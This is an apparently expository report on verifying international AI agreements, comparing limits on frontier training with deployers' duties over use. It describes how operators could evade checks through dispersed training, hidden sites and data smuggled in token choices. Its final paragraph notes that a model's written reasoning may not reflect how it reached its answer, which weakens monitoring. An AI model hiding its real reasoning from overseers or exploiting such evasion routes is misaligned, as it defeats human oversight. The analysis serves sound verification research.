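# Verifying the duties of AI deployers compared with verifying limits on frontier AI training

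## What is being verified, and by whom

Governments that want to manage the dangers of artificial intelligence by agreement can promise each other to limit how the most capable AI models are built, or to keep some control over what people do with existing models. A promise about building might read "no one here trained a model above 10^26 FLOP", while a promise about use might read "firms here prevent misuse of the models they run". Even if a government signed in good faith, its treaty partners would want to know whether it kept its word, and they would have to look at very different things depending on the kind of promise.

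A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them. During training, computers pass enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to find good values. Developers usually add a smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, to shape the model's behaviour. Inference happens afterwards, when someone gives the finished model a question or task and it computes a response. All of this uses compute, which means both the specialised chips and the work they do. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

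A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would need about 116 days. A training run of that size therefore takes a large building full of hardware and a lot of electricity. Misuse may need very little of either, since one harmful exchange with a model can last seconds. If the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), the exchange may take place on a machine that no company supervises.

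### Provers and verifiers

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The prover is the party trying to show that it complies, and the verifier is the party weighing the evidence. Under many agreements each state would be both. A verifier can collect some evidence without anyone's permission, through satellite photographs of data centres and the work of intelligence services. Harack and colleagues think these methods can reveal the broad shape of a state's activity, such as its investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably establish which computations the chips perform unless the prover cooperates.

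Duties about use add a layer of verification because chatbots are mostly run by companies rather than by the governments that sign the treaty. A government needs evidence of what those companies are doing before it can convince anyone abroad, so it acts as verifier at home and prover to its treaty partners.

Verification cannot provide certainty. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told senators considering the 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". How much doubt a state will tolerate depends on how much harm undetected cheating could do to it. States took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they wanted the verification problem solved first. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted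 that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If governments come to see frontier AI as decisive for military power, they will presumably want verification closer to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Proving that something did not happen

A state can prove it has some AI capability by demonstrating it. Harack and colleagues observe that the established way to prove possession of nuclear weapons is to detonate one. To prove it lacks the capability, a state has to rule out every place where the capability might be. Inspectors can visit the sites that a state has declared and compare what they find with the declaration. The declaration may also leave out some activity, but an honest government that has left nothing out has no undeclared site from which to provide evidence.

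In practice, inspectors work around this by starting from declarations, because these make concrete claims that can turn out false, and by searching separately for omissions and inconsistencies. It also helps if the forbidden activity needs an input whose total quantity is known. The more of that input the prover can account for, the less is left for hidden activity.

Compute is such an input. Suppose a country has 20,000 of the chips described above, which can perform at most about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors can tie 90 per cent of that capacity to permitted work or idle time, about 6.3 × 10^25 remains, too little for a run above the limit within that year. If they can account for only 80 per cent, about 1.3 × 10^26 remains, enough for a forbidden run. The calculation covers only the chips inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues mention secret chip production as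 one way around it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, mentions renting data-centre capacity in a different jurisdiction as another.

Unlike frontier training, misuse does not stand out by how much computing it uses. A request for help with a cyberattack runs on the same chips as a request for help with homework and may take about as much computing. The difference lies in the content and the user's purpose, so inspectors could account for every operation in a data centre and still not know whether any misuse took place. A state's laws are not sufficient evidence either. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can produce its legal codes and even its record of enforcement, but would struggle to show that it was not quietly doing something else that undermined them.

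### What the verifier learns along the way

Evidence that satisfies a verifier may also give it an advantage over the party being inspected, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who come to a military base to count weapons also learn about the base. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors in Iraq because he worried they might expose his security apparatus to foreign powers that wanted to attack his regime. Inspections can also expose commercial secrets. One of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol is that inspectors would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology firms.

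The severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is and how much the method reveals beyond compliance. It also depends on what the other side's spies already know, since a state loses nothing by disclosing what its rival already has. A method that gave the verifier only "compliant" or "not compliant" might involve no trade-off.

Verifying a limit on training mostly risks exposing secrets about hardware and methods. The Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of computing equipment could reveal other strategic information, and a military that depends on AI chips will not want an adversary to know where they are. For duties about use, the most informative evidence is the record of what people typed and what the model returned, which may contain medical histories, company plans and officials' drafts. Harack and colleagues concentrate on state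 secrets and say little about corporate and personal ones, reasoning that a mechanism good enough to reassure an intelligence agency will probably satisfy a business. That is plausible for equipment inside a data centre, but less obviously true of a regulator reading chat logs, where the main risk is to the privacy of ordinary users.

### Developer states and deployer states

A developer builds AI models, and a deployer uses them or offers them to users, whether or not it built them. A company that trains a chatbot and sells access to it is both. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer extend the distinction to countries. Writing in late 2024, they counted perhaps two to four genuine developer states, with the United States and China at the centre, and classed most of the world as deployer states, which mainly use models from elsewhere. Cost explains much of this. They conservatively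 estimated that developing a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, costs around $100 million.

A role-based scheme is an agreement that gives the two groups different obligations. Developer states would accept limits on frontier training, the runs that produce the most capable models of their time. Deployer states would accept three duties concerning use:

- to prevent misuse of models in their territory;
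- to control access, which means deciding who may use a model or hold a copy of its weights;
- to report incidents when something goes wrong.

The same state can be subject to both training limits and deployer duties. The United States would be, because American companies train frontier models and American hospitals, banks and agencies use them.

The line between deployer and developer is blurry even for companies. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer can take on the heavier obligations of a provider (the Act's word for developer) by putting its own name on a high-risk system or significantly modifying one. Hacker and colleagues argue that fine-tuning should have this effect only when it changes the risks, for example by removing safety features. A Californian bill instead treated anyone who spent more than ten million dollars on fine-tuning as a developer. That test is easier to apply, but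 it misses cheap modifications that make a model much more dangerous. A treaty would face the same difficulty, since a country with no frontier laboratory may still host a firm that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

If duties about use prove harder to check than limits on training, a role-based scheme would assign the harder duties mainly to the countries with the fewest people and tools for checking them.

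### Conduct and result

International lawyers distinguish duties of conduct from duties of result. A duty of conduct requires a party to do a specified thing or make a specified effort. For example, every firm that offers a model must run a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. A duty of result requires a party to achieve an outcome, such as that no one in the country uses a model to make a weapon. "Firms here prevent misuse" could mean either. Negotiators may well like that ambiguity, but it would leave inspectors with no way of knowing what to ask for.

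If the duty is to operate a filter, an inspector can examine the declared filter by reading its settings, sending it test requests and looking at records of what it blocked. The inspector must still verify a negative claim, though a smaller one, because a filter that worked on the day of the visit may have been off the week before. But at least the inspector knows where to look. If the duty is to ensure that no misuse occurs, one confirmed case shows a violation, but no number of months without a known case proves compliance, since the safeguards may be working or nobody may be watching. On a simple count of known cases, a state with poor monitoring would look better than one with good monitoring.

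The outcome also may not show how diligent a firm was, since a determined criminal may get past a careful firm's safeguards and a careless firm may be lucky. The wording of a duty can also obscure whether it concerns conduct or outcomes. Incident reporting appears to concern only conduct, but the dispute will usually be over an incident that nobody reported, and the accused government will have to argue that there was no incident or that it could not have known of one.

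The training limit, as originally worded, is also a duty of result. A treaty could recast it as a duty of conduct by requiring states to register every large training run. The original wording is tolerable because the forbidden result requires so much hardware. Harack and colleagues do not think that outsiders can verify rules about data-centre computations today, but they expect that five years of serious effort could make this possible for both training and running models. That would help verify a duty of conduct such as "this model must run behind this filter", which is a rule about computation. It would be much less help in establishing what a user meant to do with the model's answer.

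### The position in December 2026

No agreement in force caps frontier training or divides duties between developer and deployer states. The nearest thing to a binding instrument is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention addresses whether AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no ceiling on compute. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from the Council's member states, according to the entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 but gives no date of entry into force.

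The broadest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to bind anyone. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with participants from nearly 170 states, and meets again in New York in May 2027. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that delegations split over whether human rights should anchor the discussion and said very little about where states might deal with AI risks to peace and security. Universal access to the technology was the theme most likely to yield commitments. If it does, there will be more deployment to monitor, in more countries. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said at a UN summit that week that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible".

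The United States and China have got somewhat further with each other, but they have not agreed on duties that anyone could check. In May they agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which this report treats as access control, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's Commerce Ministry described a session within the September trade consultations as the first such dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a further exchange by November. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify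 which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would first require both governments to have domestic systems that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even the two leading developer states would therefore need domestic reporting before they could exchange reliable information.

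After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding, so a verifier would have no text to check either side's conduct against. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so a treaty limit on frontier training currently lacks the support of the state whose companies it would constrain most.

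## How a limit on training would be verified

Breaking a limit on training takes hardware, and a verifier can work out roughly how much. Most writers on the subject measure it in H100s, after an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. During a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 is a more realistic average. In 90 days one chip then does

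4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would keep about 32,000 of these chips busy for 90 days. If each draws 1.4 kW, counting its share of the server and the cooling, the site needs about 45 MW. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 320 chips and 0.45 MW. Anyone willing to wait can manage with less:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips for 90 days | Power | Chips for two years | Power |
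|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 4,000 | 5.5 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 400 | 0.55 MW |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 40 | 0.055 MW |

Developers have little reason to do long training runs today, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the longest run worth doing as T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman calculates that it would rise to 740 days under a treaty that slowed all three. A successful treaty would therefore make slow, small training runs more attractive, and these are the hardest to find.

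### Following chips from the factory

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip through testing, packaging and installation. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the parties would halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, although a secret factory would be easier to build if a treaty had to cover simpler chips.

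Each chip then needs a chain of custody, a record of its owner and location until it is destroyed. A verifier can inspect a random sample of chips instead of checking every record. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest supplementing this with cameras and identifiers that are hard to forge.

Chips might also report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, signing its answers with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, each response time would show the farthest the chip could be from that server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the key as the main weak point, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

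Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as an H100, they could do about thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The chips presumably belong to many owners who are not planning such runs. Still, a treaty that began now would start with far more untraced chips than a single violation would need.

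### Declaring and inspecting sites

Owners would have to declare their data centres. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start doing this immediately if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues also suggest a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design during construction so that nobody can add a hidden room later.

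States may not want to disclose where their compute is. Baker and colleagues consider its location less sensitive than what it is used for, because a competitor would gain little directly from a list of buildings but a great deal from a copy of a model's weights. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, even though this could help an enemy choose targets.

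### Looking for sites that nobody declared

At Koopmanschap and Barten's slightly lower allowance of 1 kW per chip, a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws around 10 MW. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment distinguishes it from most commercial buildings. It has large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers, while only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of air conditioning found in 43 per cent of US commercial buildings.

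Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote software to detect data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every site below. The sample included only four sites below 10 MW, so this is weak evidence for a precise cut-off, but it fits what they found about cooling.

Electricity records are useful down to about the same size. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and many more ordinary businesses use that much power.

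A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would thus need a site about three times as large as the smallest that satellites reliably find. If the developer spread the run over two years, the site would fall below that size, and the site for a 10^24 run would be far below it over either period. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure comes from one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and they would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state were. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of verification as the cap falls. Scher and Thiergart had already concluded that a treaty should mainly track chips and use the search for secret buildings as a supplement.

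### Accounting for what the chips did

A verifier that has found all of a country's chips knows how much computing the country could do, but not what the chips were used for. The 32,000 chips that could carry out a forbidden training run in 90 days could instead be used to answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, or could sit idle, and counting them every morning would not reveal the difference.

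Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into four subgoals. The verifier has to establish that:

- the declared workloads took place as described;
- those workloads comply with the rules;
- the declared data centres did no large undeclared work;
- there are no large undeclared data centres, or scattered chips that together amount to one.

A cheater will target whichever of these subgoals is easiest to get around, so the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest part. Chip tracking and searches serve the last subgoal but give the verifier very little information about the others.

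Compute accounting checks for undeclared work at known sites. It applies the calculation used earlier for a country with 20,000 chips, with the operator's log of what each chip did as evidence. The larger the fleet, the more accurate the log must be. For a company with a million H100s, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP uses 3.2 per cent of capacity. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period uses 0.03 per cent, which the company could easily pass off as breakdowns and maintenance.

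Verifiers can check a log without reading the company's data by measuring the chips from outside. If an operator secretly trains a model alongside a declared job, the declared job will take longer than it should or the chips will draw more power than the job requires. Baker and colleagues expect these measurements to have significant error bars. They think the method suits the early years of a treaty, when a serious violation would still use a lot of compute.

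Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They argue that inspectors at known sites monitor every chip individually, so a lower cap does not in itself weaken their checks. But they assume the verifier can demand that operators switch off any hardware whose use it cannot confirm. If a state refused that condition, the verifier would still face a margin of error in its accounts, which would need to be a hundred times as accurate for a cap of 10^24 as for a cap of 10^26.

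### Testing the declared workloads

An operator could also write a false log that is internally consistent. To catch this, the verifier can repeat parts of the training. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, starts from the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result roughly matches the later one. The verifier cannot require an exact match because chips round numbers, so small differences in the order of calculation change the last digits.

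A dishonest developer might forge a series of saved copies that passes this test without having done the training. Researchers have devised further tests for such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues still list the problem as open. The verifier also needs the developer's code, data and weights to repeat any of the training, and no company will simply hand these over. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides guard, where the developer controls what information leaves and the verifier makes sure the machines' results can be trusted.

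Once the verifier trusts a declaration, comparing it with the cap is easy. The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text, typically part of a word) that it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would break a cap of 10^25 and comply with one of 10^26, and nobody has to judge what the model is for.

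### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so a treaty that used several would still be verifiable if one failed.

| Layer | What it sees | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, data and model that each chip uses | Features secure enough to resist a state; insecure chips may need replacing |
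| Network taps | Data passing between chips | A complete method for matching traffic to a declared workload; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and other physical traces | Reliable ways to infer the amount of computing; the sensors themselves; guarded clusters for repeating work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and decide to report | Formal programmes with protection for staff; no new technology |
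| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips in what employees say | Agreed access and limits on questions; no new technology |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted communications and computer systems | Evidence that other countries can check for themselves |

Most of the technological layers have not been built. Chips with some of the necessary security features exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. But these features have a poor record against attackers. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

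A more drastic option would make chips stop working unless the verifier kept renewing a licence. This would soon disable chips in hidden data centres too, but it would also let whoever issued the licences shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which helps only if the parties trust one another to some extent.

The layers that depend on people could start much sooner. Training a frontier model takes a large staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A government that wanted to cheat could use a smaller team and keep it under surveillance. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could reveal a violation.

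Scher and Thiergart also judged that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They put more emphasis on physical access as a substitute for missing technology, and were especially interested in limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be fast enough for text to and from users but too slow for gradients, the weight corrections that chips exchange during training. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code.

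### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a more detailed design for one piece of this system, a gateway through which all of a data centre's traffic would pass. The gateway would compute a hash of each batch of data, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

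The verifier receives only the hashes. It can later choose one and require the operator to produce the matching data and repeat the computation in a secure facility to show that the declared model generated the data. These checks can be infrequent. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, since 1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96.

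An operator might hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in the technical fields at the start of each packet. To prevent this, the gateway would send packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. Optical splitters would let each side watch the equipment the other relies on, so the two sides would not need to agree on a processor they both trusted.

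Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in Python but have not built it. The simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, while their worst-case estimate for a data centre with 100,000 chips is 40 gigabytes a second, about 8,000 times as much. They argue that commercial network equipment already handles traffic at such speeds, and they estimate that disks to store a year of the data centre's output would cost about €22.5 million, under 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. If they are right, neither speed nor storage is the main obstacle.

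The biggest leak Cankaya and colleagues found is in the model's answers. A repeated computation does not reproduce the original exactly, so an operator can choose between equally plausible tokens and encode data in the choices. They estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the operator controls every answer and the chips run at full capacity.

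Software that makes models' outputs exactly reproducible would stop most of the leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software intended to do this at scale. Even then, the gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it would not stop the run. It would also fail if the operator had another cable the verifier did not know about.

### What MIRI's draft would limit

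The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, with reasons for each provision, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

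This is a very low cap. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a lower limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think guessing too high would be far worse than guessing too low.

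Satellites could detect little of a 10^24 FLOP training run, so the draft relies on controlling chips. It would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips at those sites.

Sixteen chips at the rate used above would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is slow enough to discourage most people. They would reach 10^22 in 18 days. Under the draft, someone could therefore use unmonitored equipment to carry out a run that needs approval.

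Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient at the time of writing, but they concede that the political will for it does not exist. Scher, Thiergart and Rahman all wrote their analyses for MIRI, so much of the detailed work on verifying a training limit comes from an organisation that wants one. They can still be critical of MIRI's proposals, as Rahman produced the most damaging calculation about its draft.

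### Training spread over many small sites

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange data constantly, so developers put them in one building. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces how often chips at different sites need to exchange data. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them and continue training.

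Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much training a developer could do using sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each and internet connections of 100 megabits a second, which is slower than the average American download speed.

| Limit to exceed (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Size of an ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
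| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Nobody has trained a model this way at the larger scales. Covenant-72B, the largest published run with these methods, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's cap. Rahman fitted the simulator's main settings to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the run of 10^26 FLOP requires thousands. He considers the finding that developers could cross the thresholds robust, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the exact figures at the top of the range.

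Even allowing for that, the results suggest that dispersal is a much bigger threat to a low cap than to a high one. Passing a cap of 10^26 with dispersed chips takes about 75,000 of them, compared with about 4,000 at one large site running for two years. The resulting model is only as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth of the size. A developer who cheats this way avoids a conspicuous building but has to obtain and maintain far more chips, which gives chip tracking and whistleblowers more chances to expose the violation. Passing a cap of 10^24 takes only 32 chips in two rooms, so chip tracking would have to be almost perfect to prevent it.

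Rahman does not expect limits on internet speed or traffic monitoring to help much, because the sites need less than 40 megabits a second and can disguise their traffic patterns. Better compression also weakens Scher and Thiergart's idea of slow links between groups of chips. Covenant's developers shrank the data they exchanged by a factor of 146 with almost no loss of quality. Rahman recommends combining chip registries with inspections, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. He would also require sites with a lot of memory to register even if their chips are slow, since memory determines how large a model a site can hold.

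### Cheaper algorithms

A cap in FLOP limits the computing used to train a model, but improving algorithms keep reducing how much is needed to reach the same capability. Rahman uses an estimate that pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) becomes three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. To keep prohibiting it, the treaty would have to lower the cap by a factor of 100, and the verifier would have to look for 320 chips instead of 32,000.

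To address this, MIRI's draft restricts research into better AI algorithms and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Rahman assumes that efficiency would still grow by 50 per cent a year under such restrictions. If they work, the same hundredfold improvement would take about eleven years, much longer than without them.

But research is much harder to observe than training. A few people can develop an idea with small experiments, and an inspector who finds them may not be able to tell whether their work is forbidden. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. Verifying a ban on research is more like verifying a duty to prevent misuse, because inspectors don't have large amounts of equipment to look for.

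Baker and colleagues do not think a limit on compute can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to make sure governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap. On that view, a cap may be worth having even if it becomes unenforceable after some years.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

Besides pre-training, developers can make a model more capable through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, the same operation the model performs for a customer.

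It is difficult to tell reinforcement learning from ordinary use by measuring a chip's power or connections, because the chips that generate the model's attempts at tasks mainly send out text and occasionally receive new weights. Rahman notes that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are also easier than pre-training to spread over many sites.

The treaty would have to state which computation counts toward the limit. Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 10^24 FLOP, nine-tenths of it to generate the model's attempts at tasks and the rest to adjust the weights. If only the adjustments count, the run counts as 10^23 FLOP. If everything counts, the developer has a reason to pass off the attempts as answers to customers.

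Baker and colleagues' approach is less vulnerable to this because it does not depend on recognising training from the outside. The operator must declare all large workloads, including inference, and the verifier tests whether they happened as described. To repeat an adjustment to the weights, the verifier needs the data used for it, which it could compare with the answers the company claims to have sold. The verifier would then be handling records of what people asked the model, which raises the same privacy problems as verifying use.

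Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Rahman points out that longer computation can substitute for some training, and a cap on training would not limit it. MIRI's draft has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training after the initial stage. One unmonitored set of 16 chips would reach that limit in about six months, and anyone who started from an open-weight model would not need to do any pre-training.

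Koopmanschap and Barten also describe a proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues under which a developer would need a licence for any modification that made a model more capable, however little computing it took. Capability is closer to what governments worry about than the number of operations used in training. To enforce the rule, however, inspectors would need someone to tell them about each modified model, and would then have to test what it can do.

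## How the running of a deployed model would be verified

Governments could also agree on rules for models that developers have already finished. A treaty might let companies run only models that had passed a safety test, require a filter on every request, or reserve some capabilities for approved users. Harack and colleagues consider rules about deployment generally harder to verify than rules about development, for four reasons:

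- People use models in many places, on many kinds of equipment and for many purposes, so it is hard to write rules that suit every setting.
- Checking use is likely to require much more private and security-sensitive information than checking development.
- A small amount of use might be enough to help someone make a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier would have to look closely at a large share of all use.
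- Most existing methods of proving that a model ran as claimed take many times as long as running it.

Yet Harack and colleagues expect that rules on inference in data centres could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about mobile devices that carry their own AI. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years. So verifiability may depend less on whether a chip is training or running a model than on whether it sits in a data centre that inspectors can enter.

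### How little computing a misuse takes

A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it processes. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters processes a million tokens in one long session, about as much text as several novels. This takes about

2 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP,

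or one five-hundred-millionth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. An H100 working at the average rate used earlier would need a little over eight minutes. The estimate leaves out the extra work that very long conversations require, but even ten times as much would be a tiny fraction of a training run. Many harmful requests would also be far shorter than a million tokens.

Compute accounting cannot detect a session this small. If inspectors in the earlier example of a country with 20,000 chips could tie 99 per cent of the chips' yearly capacity to permitted work, the remaining 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would be far too little for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but enough for about 30 million of these sessions. A harmful session could also be part of the permitted work, as a paying customer's request.

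Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. The scheme can cover a large company's service as a whole. For example, a treaty could require developers to test how much a frontier model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. An inspector could verify this without reading users' conversations, because the rule concerns only the model. However, verifying a ban on helping anyone build a weapon would require evidence about individual sessions.

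### Plans, transcripts and proofs

Harack and colleagues describe three records that would make the running of a model verifiable. One is the inference plan, which contains everything needed to run the model in a way others can reproduce. It identifies the model by a fingerprint and lists the machines that will run it. It can also specify forbidden topics, a limit on the computing each request may use, and different rules for different groups of users. The plan can be short if the rule is simple. For example, if companies may run only models that have passed a test, the fingerprint and the list of machines might be enough.

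A verifier can examine the operator's plan before the model starts. To make sure the operator then follows it, the verifier could rely on chips that stay locked until they receive a signed plan, or compare the plan with fingerprints of the data that entered the data centre.

An inference transcript records an exchange with the model, including at least the model's fingerprint, the input, the output and some metadata. A proof of inference is evidence that the declared model produced this transcript. A verifier with enough computing power can obtain one by rerunning the request with the same random numbers, if the operator's software makes outputs reproducible. Having the hardware sign a statement about which model it ran is much quicker, but then the verifier has to trust the hardware.

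Suppose a company declares that it runs a tested model behind a filter. If it secretly switches to a different model, a repeated request will usually give a different answer. If it turns off the filter, the verifier will notice only if the transcript also records what the filter did. If it leaves a session out of the log, the remaining transcripts will show nothing wrong. To detect the omission, the verifier needs independent evidence of the traffic, such as from the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

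The verifier can check exchanges as they happen or afterwards. Checking during inference lets the verifier stop an answer before the user receives it and examine intermediate steps that are too large or too sensitive to store, such as the reasoning some models write out before they answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cautions that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of compliance.

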